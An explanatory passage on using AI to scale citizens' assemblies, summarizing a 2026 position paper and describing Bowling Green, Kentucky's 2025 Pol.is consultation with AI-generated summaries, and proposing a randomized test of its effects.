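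In *Position*, Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) argue for using AI on a much larger scale. Citizens' assemblies usually have 50 to 200 members because trained staff and venues are expensive, while AI can summarize or moderate for each extra participant at little cost. Enríquez et al. want AI to support discussion but stay out of formal decisions, and they warn that its summaries often under-represent minority views. Several platforms already have useful features that don't depend on chatbots, such as limits on how often one person can comment.

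One of these platforms, Pol.is, lets people submit short statements and vote on other people's, then groups participants by how they voted. In early 2025, Bowling Green, Kentucky, and the surrounding county used it to ask residents about the area's future, and Google's AI tools helped summarize the answers. About 8,000 people took part, far more than could fit into a public meeting. But there was no comparison group to show whether taking part helped residents understand or trust their opponents. A city could test this by inviting a random half of its volunteers to take part first and surveying everyone before the other half starts.
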